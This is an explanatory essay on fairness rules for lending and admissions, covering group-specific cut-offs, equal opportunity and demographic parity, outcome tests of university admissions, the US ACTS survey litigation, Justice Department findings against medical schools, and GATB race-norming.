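Suppose a bank makes $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $700 on a default. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use these figures in an interactive guide for Google. If an applicant has a chance p of repaying, the expected profit in dollars is:

300p − 700(1 − p) = 1,000p − 700

The expected profit is zero at p = 70%. A bank that only wants profit therefore lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%, whatever their group. Similarly, a college that only wants successes uses one cut-off on the predicted chance of success for every group.

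The credit score that corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment can still differ between groups. In the guide's simulated data, blue and orange applicants are equally likely to repay, but their scores are distributed differently, and the most profitable rule sets a higher cut-off for blue applicants. The guide says the groups "are held to different standards," which is true of the scores, but the bank breaks even at a 70% chance of repayment in both groups.

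### Two kinds of equality

Some people want a lender to approve the same share of each group, a rule computer scientists call demographic parity. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a lender can satisfy this rule by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that the rule excludes a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. They instead propose "equal opportunity", which requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the lender approves the same share of the people who would repay in each group.

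To see what each demand does, suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the bank, whose predictions are calibrated in both groups. The predicted chances of repaying are spread evenly between 60% and 100% in group A and between 20% and 100% in group B, so 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. The table shows the most profitable rule of each kind.

| | Profit only | Equal true positive rates | Equal approval |
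|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the predicted chance, A / B | 70% / 70% | 77% / 62% | 80% / 60% |
| Loans, A / B | 750 / 375 | 575 / 470 | 500 / 500 |
| True positive rate, A / B | 80% / 53% | 64% / 64% | 56% / 67% |
| Defaults | 169 | 154 | 150 |
| Defaults if a common cut-off gave as many loans | 169 | 145 | 133 |
| Profit | $168,750 | $159,000 | $150,000 |

Requiring equal true positive rates reduces the bank's profit by about 6%, and requiring equal approval rates reduces it by 11%. Total defaults fall under both rules, but only because the bank lends less. With equal approval rates, 150 of its 1,000 loans default, whereas 133 would default if it made the same number of loans using a common cut-off.

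Equal approval also changes which group can complain about error rates. Under the profit-only rule, members of group B who would repay are less likely to get a loan than members of group A who would repay, but under equal approval they are more likely to get one.

If group B is the disadvantaged group, both adjusted rules are affirmative action in the narrow sense. Hardt and colleagues say that in some situations their rule can be thought of as a form of affirmative action, and they call it "predictive affirmative action".

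### Why the best rule still uses cut-offs

Under equal approval, the bank does best by taking the strongest applicants from each group, as a college does when it wants a mixed class. It therefore sets a cut-off within each group and only has to decide how many loans to make. To keep approval equal, it must add loans in pairs, one from each group. With cut-offs of 80% for group A and 60% for group B, the next loan to group A would earn $100 and the next loan to group B would lose $100, so the bank would gain nothing from another pair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under equal approval always sets a cut-off within each group, and that this rule is essentially unique.

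To equalise true positive rates, the bank has to approve a certain number of people in each group who would repay. Four applicants with a 60% chance of repaying include an average of 2.4 who would repay, and so do three applicants with an 80% chance. But the four produce an average of 1.6 defaults, compared with 0.6 for the three. Approving the applicants most likely to repay first again leads to the fewest defaults, so the best rule is a cut-off within each group, as Hardt and colleagues show.

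A lender can also close only part of the gap in approval rates. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that group-specific cut-offs remain the most accurate method when the law or the lender sets a maximum difference, or a minimum ratio, between approval rates. The first changes to the cut-offs cost little because they affect people close to the break-even point. In the example, cut-offs of 75% and 65% halve the gap for about $4,700, a quarter of the cost of closing it completely.

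### The cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and classed borrowers as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cut-off for loans on the best terms, corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting, so Hardt and colleagues assumed that the lender breaks even at that rate.

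| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| 82% predicted chance for everyone, so scores differ by race | 100% |
| One credit score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The differences in raw-score cut-offs that accuracy produced were worth only 0.7% of profit. Requiring equal true positive rates cost ten times as much, and requiring equal approval rates cost more than forty times as much. This is good evidence that deliberate adjustment is quite different from accurate prediction in practice, even though both lead to different cut-off scores for different races.

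The exact percentages matter less because Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account, which are common enough to make the rules easy to compare. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%. The rules' ranking by profit can also change. In the simulated data in Google's guide, equal approval is slightly more profitable than equal true positive rates.

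Equalising the false positive rates as well is expensive because the scores predict repayment less well for some groups. The lender can't be as accurate for those groups as it is for white borrowers, so it has to reduce its accuracy for every other group to that of the group it predicts worst, partly by approving some people at random.

Hardt and colleagues argue for equal true positive rates mainly because they give lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. A lender that only wants profit may not bother to collect better data on a small group, and reliable borrowers in that group are refused as a result. If the lender must approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group, poor predictions cost it money, and it can reduce that loss by collecting better data.

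They do not treat unequal error rates as proof of discrimination. They compare a lender that adjusts scores by race, because race helps predict repayment, with a lender that looks only at wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ between races. Only the first looks like profiling, but they construct a case in which scores, race and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution for both lenders, so no test based on these three variables can distinguish them.

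### When a loan hurts the borrower

A default also harms the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model how lending rules change a group's credit scores. Suppose repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 66.7%.

In the bank example, the profit-only rule raises group B's average score by 15.5 points, compared with 15.0 under equal approval. Equal approval gives group B 125 more loans, but the average score losses among borrowers with a 60% to 66.7% chance of repaying outweigh the other borrowers' gains. The best cut-off for group B's scores would be 66.7%, which would cost the bank only about $700. Liu and colleagues suggest directly improving the disadvantaged group's outcomes as much as a limited loss of profit allows.

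The difference here is tiny, but they prove that either kind of equality can lower a group's average score. The risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less money by lending to many more people in that group than by turning away people in the other. Requiring equal true positive rates can also lead the bank to lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This happens if the bank already approves a larger share of reliable borrowers in that group than in the other, despite approving a smaller share of the group as a whole.

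Their model assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on a person, which probably makes reduced lending look better than it is. They also find that equalising approval rates is less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness.

### Equality without using the group

A lender or employer may want to approve groups at equal rates but be unable to use group membership when it decides. Some machine-learning methods try to get around this by using group membership during training to produce a rule that does not take it as an input. Such a rule can favour a group only through features correlated with membership.

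Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job candidates. The women average 5 years of work experience and the men 11, and past hiring depended only on experience. The women also tend to have longer hair, which had no effect on hiring. When the researchers trained a rule to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input, the rule favoured long hair. It hired women and men at nearly the same rate, but it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired. It also hired some long-haired men whom the old process would have rejected.

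More ordinary features than hair length can also act as proxies for gender. Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The group-blind method then changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose other details, such as country and interests, resembled those of male applicants.

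On a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, the same method lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the gap between men's and women's approval rates. Separate cut-offs for men and women equalised the rates completely, also with 74% accuracy. Lipton and colleagues caution that the method is only an approximation, so another group-blind method might do better. But they prove that no group-blind rule can be more accurate than group-specific cut-offs that approve the same share of each group. If the other features reveal the group perfectly, a powerful enough group-blind method reproduces the group-specific cut-offs.

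Economists had studied the same thing in college admissions, where they call it colour-blind affirmative action. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, give the example of a college that puts extra weight on extracurricular activities because they differ less between racial groups than test scores do. The college uses the same weights for every applicant, so it turns away some applicants from the lower-scoring group who have high scores but few activities.

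In *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Ray and Sethi (2009) prove that when a college has only a test score, the colour-blind rule that meets a diversity target with the highest average score must admit some applicants while rejecting others who scored higher. In their example, 40% of applicants are Black, the college admits a quarter of all applicants, and it wants a fifth of its places to go to Black students. Scores have a mean of 0 for Black applicants and 1.6 for white applicants, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

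| Policy | Who gets in | Average score admitted | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target (1% of places go to Black students) | Above 1.76 | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Separate cut-offs | Black applicants above 0.81, white applicants above 1.90 | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Best colour-blind rule | 0.07 to 0.30, or above 1.94 | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Best colour-blind rule that never penalises a higher score | Above 2.13, and 14% of those from −0.92 to 2.13 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

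The best colour-blind rule admits an applicant who scores 0.2 and rejects one who scores 1.8, because most people who score around 0.2 are Black. Applicants who knew this would have a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. Ray and Sethi suggest that a college could get a similar result by recruiting both at elite schools and at largely segregated schools with lower scores. The gap in average scores between admitted Black and white students is 1.21 with separate cut-offs and 2.05 under the best colour-blind rule, so hiding race can strengthen the stereotypes that a diverse class was supposed to weaken.

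Fryer and colleagues identify a further drawback in the long run. In their model, applicants choose how hard to work at school. A colour-blind college weakens the link between effort and admission, and as it gets close to admitting each group in proportion to its numbers, the share of applicants who work hard approaches zero. A college that uses race openly can reach the same target without this effect. Real students have reasons to work hard besides a place at a selective college, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

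### Better data instead of a lower cut-off

Separate cut-offs change which applicants a lender approves without giving it more information about them. Garg and colleagues make the same point about affirmative action at colleges. Reich proposes that lenders gather more data on the group with the lower repayment rate, and calls this "affirmative information".

The argument starts from an identity for the true positive rate in each group:

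true positive rate = repayment rate among those approved × share approved ÷ base rate

A lender can raise the true positive rate of a group with a lower base rate to match the other group's by approving more of its members relative to the number who would repay, or by choosing among them more accurately. By Reich's Theorem 1, if prediction is imperfect and the true positive rates are equal, either the group's share of approvals exceeds its share of all the people who would repay, or its approvals and rejections are both more reliable than the other group's, or both. The first is true in the bank example with equal true positive rates, where Bs are 43% of those who would repay and 45% of those approved.

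Reich compared affirmative action with affirmative information in the US Census survey described earlier. About 93% of people with more than a high-school education paid their bills, compared with 89% of the rest. For affirmative action, Reich lowered the cut-off for the less-educated group until the true positive rates matched. For affirmative information, Reich kept a single cut-off but added many more details about the less-educated group to the model, including food security, family structure and use of social programmes. This reduced the average squared error for that group from 0.098 to 0.092.

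With the lender's intended cut-off held fixed, affirmative action raised the less-educated group's true positive rate more than affirmative information did, but a smaller share of loans was repaid. Reich then let the lender choose new cut-offs to maximise profit. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter with the better-educated group, whose true positive rate fell while the less-educated group's rose to meet it. If a default cost about 45 times what a good loan earned, the lender stopped lending altogether. Under affirmative information, the better-educated group was hardly affected, and the less-educated group did better than under affirmative action unless defaults cost relatively little.

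Suppose 200 applicants each have a predicted 60% chance of repaying, and the bank's cut-off is 70%. The bank rejects them all, including the 120 who would repay. If it then learns from new data that half have an 80% chance and half a 40% chance, it approves the first 100, of whom 80 would repay.

Now suppose all 200 start with a 75% chance of repaying. The bank approves everyone, including the 150 who would repay. If new data split them into one half at 90% and another at 60%, the bank rejects the second half, including 60 people who would repay. The new data raise the bank's expected profit in both examples, but raise the group's true positive rate only in the first.

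More data therefore helps a group's reliable borrowers most when the lender is selective. If the lender gains $300 from a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, the cut-off of 70% would be far below the average repayment rate in Reich's survey, and the benefit of more data is least certain when the cut-off is that low. Data also costs money, and some people would reasonably object to telling a bank whether they have enough to eat. But affirmative information, where it works, raises approvals without being affirmative action in the narrow sense.

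### Equal repayment rates after the decision

A lender might instead try to make its decisions equally reliable for both groups, so that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in each group, and rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate in each group if they had received loans. Calibrated predictions do not guarantee this once the lender applies a cut-off. In the bank example, a 70% cut-off happens to give an 85% repayment rate among approved applicants in both groups, but 65% of rejected As would have repaid, compared with 45% of rejected Bs.

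In 2026, Benger and Ligett gave an exact solution for the most accurate lending rule under which both groups have the same repayment rate among the approved and the same rate among the rejected. Their solution covers scores that take a finite number of values and are calibrated within each group. For each group, they work out every pair of repayment rates that some rule could produce. A rule that meets the fairness condition must use a pair that is possible in both groups, and they prove that the most accurate such rule lies on the boundary of the set of shared pairs.

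On credit scores for Black and white Americans, the most accurate unconstrained rule gets 88.2% of decisions right. Among the people it approves, 91% of white borrowers and 79% of Black borrowers repay. Under Benger and Ligett's rule, the repayment rate in both groups is 91% for those approved and 23% for those rejected, while accuracy falls only to 86.8%.

A lending rule can require that the share of applicants who would repay is the same in every group, both among those approved (p) and among those rejected (q). This costs the lender little, but it does not make approval rates equal. If a share π of a group would repay, the lender must approve a share (π − q)/(p − q) of that group. With p = 91% and q = 23%, the lender approves 84% of a group in which 80% would repay, and 54% of a group in which 60% would repay.

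The rule also has to use randomness for white applicants, so it can reject one white applicant and approve another who is less likely to repay. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz had already found this kind of unfairness within groups. They also showed that a lender that only has to equalise repayment among the people it approves can sometimes profit most by approving one group's least promising applicants and rejecting its best.

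Sometimes no satisfactory rule exists. In the bank example, every A has at least a 60% chance of repaying, so rejected As would repay more than 60% of the time. Rejected Bs could match that only if the bank rejected better Bs than it approved. Approved Bs would then repay less than 60% of the time, which approved As could never match. Benger and Ligett note that an overlap becomes harder to find as the number of groups grows, and suggest that lenders with many groups may have to settle for small differences.

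## A selective UK degree course: inferring preference from later results

An outsider judging a university usually has only a list of who got in and how they did afterwards, which is much less than a researcher with credit records has. The staff don't record their predictions, which draw on references and interviews that nobody else sees. If the admitted students from one group get worse results, the staff may have accepted a lower predicted outcome from that group, or they may have held everyone to the same standard.

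### Averages and margins

Economists use outcome tests to detect prejudice by comparing how people from different groups perform after being selected. The economist Gary Becker set out the underlying idea in 1957. An employer who dislikes a group will hire its members only if they are good enough to make up for the dislike, so those who barely got the job should outperform workers from other groups who barely got it.

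Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens (2012), in *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?*, apply the idea to universities. If a university cares only about academic results, the marginal student it admits from a state school should be expected to do as well as the marginal student from an independent school. If the state school student is expected to do worse, the university is favouring state school applicants, and if that student is expected to do better, it is holding them to a higher standard.

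People often compare averages instead. These can mislead, as they did in the three-grade exam, because a standard applies at the margin. When police find drugs less often on drivers from one group, for example, a critic may conclude that officers search that group on weaker grounds, but the lower average alone doesn't show this.

The entrance exam with base rates of 50% and 20% shows how large the error can be. This is what the accurate rule does:

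| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off mark | 55 | 68.9 |
| Predicted chance at the cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate among those admitted | 69% | 61% |
| Share of those admitted with a predicted chance above 65% | 58% | 30% |

The college required the same 50% chance of success from both groups, which meant that Bs needed 14 more marks than As. The admitted Bs still succeed less often, because most of them are only a little above their cut-off, while many As are far above theirs. Someone who saw only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the college had favoured group B.

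To raise the Bs' success rate to 69%, the college would have to raise their cut-off to about 73 marks, where the predicted chance of success is 60%. It would then admit fewer than 30 of every 1,000 Bs instead of 61. At any cut-off between 69 and 73 marks, the college would be stricter with Bs than with As but would still appear, from the averages, to favour Bs.

Rejected applicants can draw the opposite conclusion from the same decisions. Suppose a company on another planet hires pebble-stackers from two species, A and B, and 1,000 of each apply. Of these, 500 As and 200 Bs would be good at the job. The company hires 425 good As and 125 bad ones, and 140 good Bs and 120 bad ones.

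The company's customers and a group representing the Bs draw opposite conclusions from correct figures. The customers complain that 46% of the Bs it hired stack badly, compared with 23% of the As, and conclude that Bs were held to an easier standard. The group complains that the company rejected 30% of the good Bs but only 15% of the good As, and concludes that Bs faced a harder one.

Neither figure is enough to identify the company's standard, though. Suppose the company's test is pass/fail and it hires everyone who passes. An A who passes then has a 77% chance of being good, compared with 54% for a B who passes. Among those who fail, the chances are 17% for an A and 8% for a B. A company that hires everyone with a chance above 50%, whatever their species, would produce exactly these numbers.

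If the test gives marks on a bell curve, as the entrance exam does, the same numbers imply that the weakest A hired had a 42% chance of being good and the weakest B had a 27% chance. The customers are then right that the company accepted a lower predicted outcome from Bs, even though it also rejected twice as large a share of good Bs as of good As.

A sound outcome test therefore has to assess people near the cut-off. If a college admitted on exam marks alone, a researcher could follow the students who scored within a mark or two of it. When staff weigh many things at once, the researcher can't see the cut-off and has to allow for information that only the staff had. The later results also have to measure performance in the same way for every group.

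### Who got an offer

Bhattacharya and colleagues had data that met most of these needs. They studied three year-groups of UK applicants to a popular degree course at an unnamed, selective British university. Applicants take an aptitude test and write an essay, and the university uses the test to choose about a third of them for interview. The study covers 985 interviewed applicants, 620 men and 365 women. Of these, 548 came from state schools and 437 from independent schools.

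British students apply to study one subject, and tutors in that subject choose among them. On this course the tutors give no weight to extracurricular activities, so it is reasonable to judge their choices by academic results. All students sit the same three papers at the end of the first year, and examiners mark them without knowing who wrote them. Students also take eight papers at the end of the third year, though by then they have chosen different options.

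The university made offers at nearly the same rate to women (36.3%) and men (35.7%), and to applicants from state schools (36.1%) and independent schools (35.7%). Adjusting for exam grades, the aptitude test, the essay and the interview did not reveal a significant difference either.

Groups can have equal offer rates but face different standards. Bhattacharya and colleagues call admissions academically fair if they produce the best total results for the number of places. This requires the university to use one cut-off on expected performance for everyone, by the same swapping argument that applied to the entrance exam. In their model, a tutor uses the scores in the data, the applicant's group, and everything else in the file to estimate how the applicant will perform. The tutor makes an offer if the estimate reaches the predicted-outcome cut-off for that group, and admissions are academically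 fair if the cut-off is the same for every group.

### Finding the cut-offs without the whole file

The tutors also read references and personal statements, which the researchers did not have, so a woman admitted with weaker scores than a rejected man may have had an excellent reference. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore assume that applicants who are clearly better on everything in the data also tend to be at least as good on what is missing, though individuals can be exceptions. "Clearly better" means ahead by at least a tenth of a standard deviation on each of the aptitude test, the essay and the interview.

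Suppose that men with one set of scores are clearly better than women with another set, but 40% of those men get an offer and 60% of those women do. The median woman is then above the women's cut-off, and the median man is below the men's. Yet tutors should rate the median man higher, because his scores are better and the rest of his file is, by assumption, at least as good. The cut-offs must therefore be in this order:

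women's cut-off ≤ median woman's rating < median man's rating < men's cut-off

Finding such pairs in the data is enough to show that men faced a higher standard. It does not even require later results.

Those results are needed to measure how much higher the standard was. Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that a tutor starts from the exam mark that earlier students with similar scores went on to get, then adds or subtracts something for the rest of the file. If that starting point is 64 for the men and 61 for the women, the men's cut-off must be at least 3 points higher. Each pair gives its own minimum difference. The largest would be the most informative, but the researchers report the 80th percentile, which is more cautious and easier to test statistically. For these estimates they also extend the assumption from the median applicant to the whole distribution, so any pair counts if the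 better-scoring group had a lower chance of an offer.

| Minimum difference in the cut-off, in exam marks out of 100 | First-year exams | Final exams |
|---|---|---|
| Men above women | 3.8 (p = 0.07) | 2.0 (p = 0.09) |
| Independent schools above state schools | 2.1 (p = 0.04) | 0.75 (p = 0.46) |

The university held men to a higher standard than women and, less clearly, independent school applicants to a higher standard than state school applicants. In the first-year exams, the difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation between men and women, and just over a third between types of school.

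A p-value is the chance of an estimate this large if there were no real difference. Three of the four p-values are above the usual 5% threshold, and the school difference in the final exams could easily be noise. The evidence about the direction of the differences is stronger. When Bhattacharya and colleagues tested only whether the revealing pairs exist, they found evidence of them at the 5% level for both men and independent schools, and no sign of a difference the other way.

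Someone comparing the average marks of the men and women who enrolled would have missed most of the preference on this course. Men averaged 61.9 in the first year and women 61.0, a gap of less than one mark, whereas the estimated gap at the margin is at least 3.8. In the final exams, the averages did not differ significantly. In the entrance exam, by contrast, comparing averages would have suggested a preference that did not exist.

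### How well the result holds up

Nobody can check directly whether the references followed the same pattern as the scores. But the researchers could look for the pattern in the interview marks, which tutors give and outsiders usually don't see, by treating them as if they were also missing. In every comparison between men and women and between types of school, applicants who were better on the aptitude test and the essay also had higher interview marks at the median and at the 25th and 75th percentiles. This gives some support to the idea that the references followed the same pattern, though the essay and interview marks were only weakly correlated, at 0.12.

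They also simulated admissions with a known difference in standards between types of school, then applied their method without the interview marks. It reliably detected differences of two marks or more. When the difference was one mark or less, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The estimates changed only slightly when the threshold for judging one applicant clearly better than another was raised from a tenth of a standard deviation to a quarter.

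If tutors gave men higher interview marks than they deserved, this would shrink the estimated difference, because those men would do worse in their exams than their scores implied. Leaving out the interview marks raised the minimum difference between men and women in the final exams from about 1.9 to 2.9.

Another possible explanation is that tutors ignored sex and school altogether. A group-blind rule can produce different standards unintentionally, as the best common mark did in the entrance exam. Bhattacharya and colleagues recalculated the differences assuming that tutors predicted results without using the applicant's group. If the tutors had also used one cut-off, the differences should have disappeared. But they stayed at 2.0 for men and rose to 1.7 for independent schools, so blind admissions probably do not explain the result. The researchers add that ignoring an applicant's group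 would not be academically fair anyway if the group helps to predict results.

The study cannot establish why the standards differed. Tutors may have wanted to help groups that had been at a disadvantage, or to encourage more women to apply, since men outnumbered them by nearly two to one. Alternatively, because universities come under political and media pressure over who gets in, tutors may have tried to give each group the same chance of an offer, which fits the offer rates well. Men on this course had higher predicted results at every point in the distribution, so equal offer rates would automatically mean a higher cut-off for men. This is the equal-approval rule from lending, and the university can use it to answer anyone who compares success rates.

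The effect was affirmative action in the narrow sense, whatever the motive, at least if women count as disadvantaged on a course where they are a minority. The difference between types of school is weaker evidence, because it shrank by the final exams. State school students may have caught up, or students may have become better at choosing options that suited them. The results come from one course, and only from its second round, so they do not show how fairly the university chose whom to interview.

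### Equal standards and stereotypes

Group averages matter even when they are a bad test of the admission standard, because other people act on them. A common argument against affirmative action is that it admits weaker students from some groups, so employers and classmates come to think less of everyone in those groups. Critics who make this argument often recommend group-blind admissions.

Krishnamurthy and Edlin (2014), in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, show that negative stereotypes can persist under group-blind admissions. They say that a group faces a negative stereotype if a smaller share of its admitted students reach any given score than of the other group's. They assume that the disadvantaged group, D, becomes steadily rarer relative to the advantaged group, A, as scores rise, so that the ratio f_D(s)/f_A(s) falls as s increases, where f(s)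 is the density of a group's applicants at score s.

Suppose a college admits everyone above a score c, and let P be the share of a group's applicants who get in. Among admitted students, the ratio becomes:

f_D(s)/f_A(s) × P_A/P_D

The second fraction is the same at every score, so multiplying by it does not change the pattern. D is still rarer at higher scores, and the admitted Ds still have a lower average. The proof covers any rule that gives applicants with the same score the same chance of admission, including one that uses a lottery.

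Krishnamurthy and Edlin illustrate this with scores on the ACT, the main rival to the SAT. White test-takers in their sample average 21.8 and Black test-takers 17.1. They compare three ways to admit 60% of applicants:

| Rule | What it does to the gap in scores | Black share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A score of at least 20 for everyone | Narrows it from 4.7 to 1.9 points | 5.3% |
| A higher cut-off for Black applicants | Roughly equalises the averages | 2.8% |
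| Different chances of admission at each score | Equalises the whole distribution | 0.8% |

The average Black student admitted under the common cut-off is at the 37th percentile of admitted white students. A college could remove this gap only by setting a higher cut-off for Black applicants than for white applicants, just as the college with the entrance exam would have to require a 60% chance from Bs to equalise success rates.

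Krishnamurthy and Edlin also consider a college that cares about both equal treatment and avoiding stereotypes. If further progress towards each goal matters less as the college nears it, the best policy still sets a somewhat higher cut-off for the disadvantaged group, because a tiny departure from equal cut-offs barely reduces equal treatment but noticeably narrows the gap. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. They argue that people who want group-blind admissions must therefore put equal treatment ahead of everything else, and that concern about stereotypes adds little to their case.

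The argument is convincing that group-blind admissions would not end stereotypes, but less convincing that they would not reduce them. Lower cut-offs for a group widen the gap in averages, as Krishnamurthy and Edlin accept. They also note that some stereotypes exist only because of affirmative action. If people suspect that a student got in because of race, ending the policy would remove the grounds for that suspicion, whatever happened to the averages.

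### The American admissions tables

The US government is now collecting averages and rates of this kind on a large scale. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Education Department to gather data on whether colleges were still considering race after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling. The result was the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), a survey of four-year colleges with selective admissions.

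*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Saylor, 2026), a federal court ruling on the survey, describes the data the department proposed to collect. Colleges would count their applicants, admitted students and new students by race and sex. They would split the counts by fifths of the range of test scores and of school grades, and by family income and parents' education. They would also report students' college grades, as well as graduation rates split by test scores and school grades. The first survey also asked for data from the six previous years, and the department said it might use the data to decide where to enforce the law.

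Seventeen states sued. In April 2026 the judge, F. Dennis Saylor, excused their public colleges from the survey while the case continues. He found that the department has the authority to collect such data and may act on signs of discrimination. But he held that the states were likely to win because the department had designed the survey in a "rushed and chaotic manner" to meet the president's 120-day deadline. His order left deadlines in place for other colleges. Three weeks later he gave the same relief to 178 colleges in seven university coalitions, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026).

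The data will have gaps even where colleges did respond. Alonso (2026), in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*, reports that fewer than one in five institutions had all the data the survey required. About two-thirds needed at least the 200 hours the department had expected the work to take.

Complete tables would still be useful. Admission rates by race within a band of test scores indicate whether a college treats applicants with similar scores differently. Whether students with similar scores also get similar results can be judged from graduation rates by race within the same bands. Together, these rates could help show whether a difference in admission rates is in the direction expected from accurate prediction. Few public sources on American admissions have offered both for so many colleges.

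But a band covering a fifth of the range is wide enough to bring back the problem with averages. Suppose the college with the entrance exam admits everyone with at least 70 marks, whatever their group. Among applicants with 60 to 80 marks, it will admit 25% of the As but only 20% of the Bs, because the Bs in the band are closer to the bottom of it. In the table, this would look like a bias against Bs, though there is none.

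The tables also leave out essays, references and interviews, and they contain results only for students who enrolled. Readers cannot use them to identify the marginal student in any group. The tables are therefore a reasonable way to choose which colleges to examine more closely, but a poor basis for concluding that a college broke the law or lowered its academic standard.

### Findings against medical schools

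The Justice Department has been making such closer inspections itself, using admissions records from individual medical schools. The fullest account is the Justice Department's *United States’ April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a letter accusing Yale's medical school of favouring Black and Hispanic applicants. For students admitted to the 2025 class, it gives these medians for grades and for the MCAT, the medical school entrance test:

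| | Median grade average | Median MCAT score | Percentile of all test-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.98 | 524 | 100 |
| White | 3.97 | 524 | 100 |
| Hispanic | 3.91 | 517 | 94 |
| Black | 3.88 | 518 | 95 |

A gap between medians can arise under a common cut-off, as the ACT example shows, but at a very selective school it should be small because everyone admitted is near the top of the scale. Half of the Black students admitted had 518 or less, so a common cut-off could not have been above 518. If the school took everyone above such a cut-off, it is unlikely that half of its white students would have 524 or more, since very few people score that high. The medians make a single MCAT cut-off very unlikely, but Yale also interviews applicants and considers much besides scores.

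The gap between the white and Black medians was six points in each of the three years the department examined, one before the Supreme Court's ruling and two after. The department treats this as evidence that Yale did not change its practice after the ruling. Three years of the same gap are better evidence than one year's gap, because the gap would probably have narrowed if Yale had stopped preferring Black applicants. But Yale could also have replaced race with something related to it, such as economic disadvantage, and the letter accuses Yale of using such proxies.

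The department's strongest claim is that a Black applicant had as much as 29 times the odds of getting an interview as an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. The difference is also large when expressed as probabilities. At that ratio, if the Asian applicant had a 5% chance of an interview, the Black applicant would have had about a 60% chance. The figure is the highest the department found in what it calls a preliminary review, and its letter does not explain the calculation. Yale said that it "is confident in the rigorous admissions process we follow," according to Insurance Journal's *Justice Department Accuses Yale Medical School of Illegally Using Race in Admissions* (2026).

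The department has announced similar findings against other medical schools:

- **UCLA**, in May 2026, as reported in BMJ's *Yale School of Medicine discriminates against white and Asian students*.
- **UC Davis**, where the Justice Department says that 93% of white and certain Asian students admitted had MCAT scores at or above the average for Black students admitted. Under the race-blind ACT cut-off, the equivalent figure for white students would be about 63%, so part of that 93% could arise without any preference.
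- **UC San Diego**, in July 2026, according to Samson (2026), in *DOJ says UC San Diego med school used race*.

All of these comparisons use grades and test scores from before medical school. They can be evidence that a school treated applicants with the same scores differently because of race, which is what the department set out to prove. They do not show whether the school accepted a lower predicted outcome, because none of them includes the students' later results. If medical students follow the pattern in the College Board's figures for undergraduates, accurate prediction cannot explain a preference for Black applicants, but the MCAT scores of those admitted cannot establish that.

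A method like the one Bhattacharya and colleagues used would need each applicant's scores and admission decision, and the later results of those who enrolled. The US government sued Harvard for applicant-level records in February 2026. *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard* (Chiasson and Spenner, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case on November 2 because the Justice Department had not shown that it took the required steps to seek Harvard's voluntary compliance first. He did not decide whether Harvard must hand over the records, so the government can correct its procedure and sue again.

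## US law on group-specific cut-offs, from employment tests to admissions

The main question in American discrimination law is whether an institution treated someone differently because of race or sex, and an accurate prediction rarely excuses doing so. The Justice Department can therefore find against a medical school without showing that anyone the school favoured did worse later. Congress applied the same principle to employment tests in 1991, after a dispute over a test that a federal agency had been scoring separately by race.

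### Percentiles within each group

State job offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test of cognitive, perceptual and physical skills, to decide which jobseekers to refer to employers. The US Employment Service, a Labor Department agency, supplied the test and had concluded by 1980 that it helped to predict performance in virtually every job (Gottfredson, 1994, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*). But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below.

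An employer who took the highest scorers would therefore hire few Black applicants and might be sued. The Supreme Court had ruled in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971) that a test that excluded one group more than another (a "disparate impact") could be unlawful unless the employer showed a business need for it.

The Service solved this problem by ranking applicants within their own group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other". It combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs, and converted each score into a percentile within that group. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Job offices referred people in order of percentile and did not tell employers which group an applicant had been compared with. This practice became known as race-norming.

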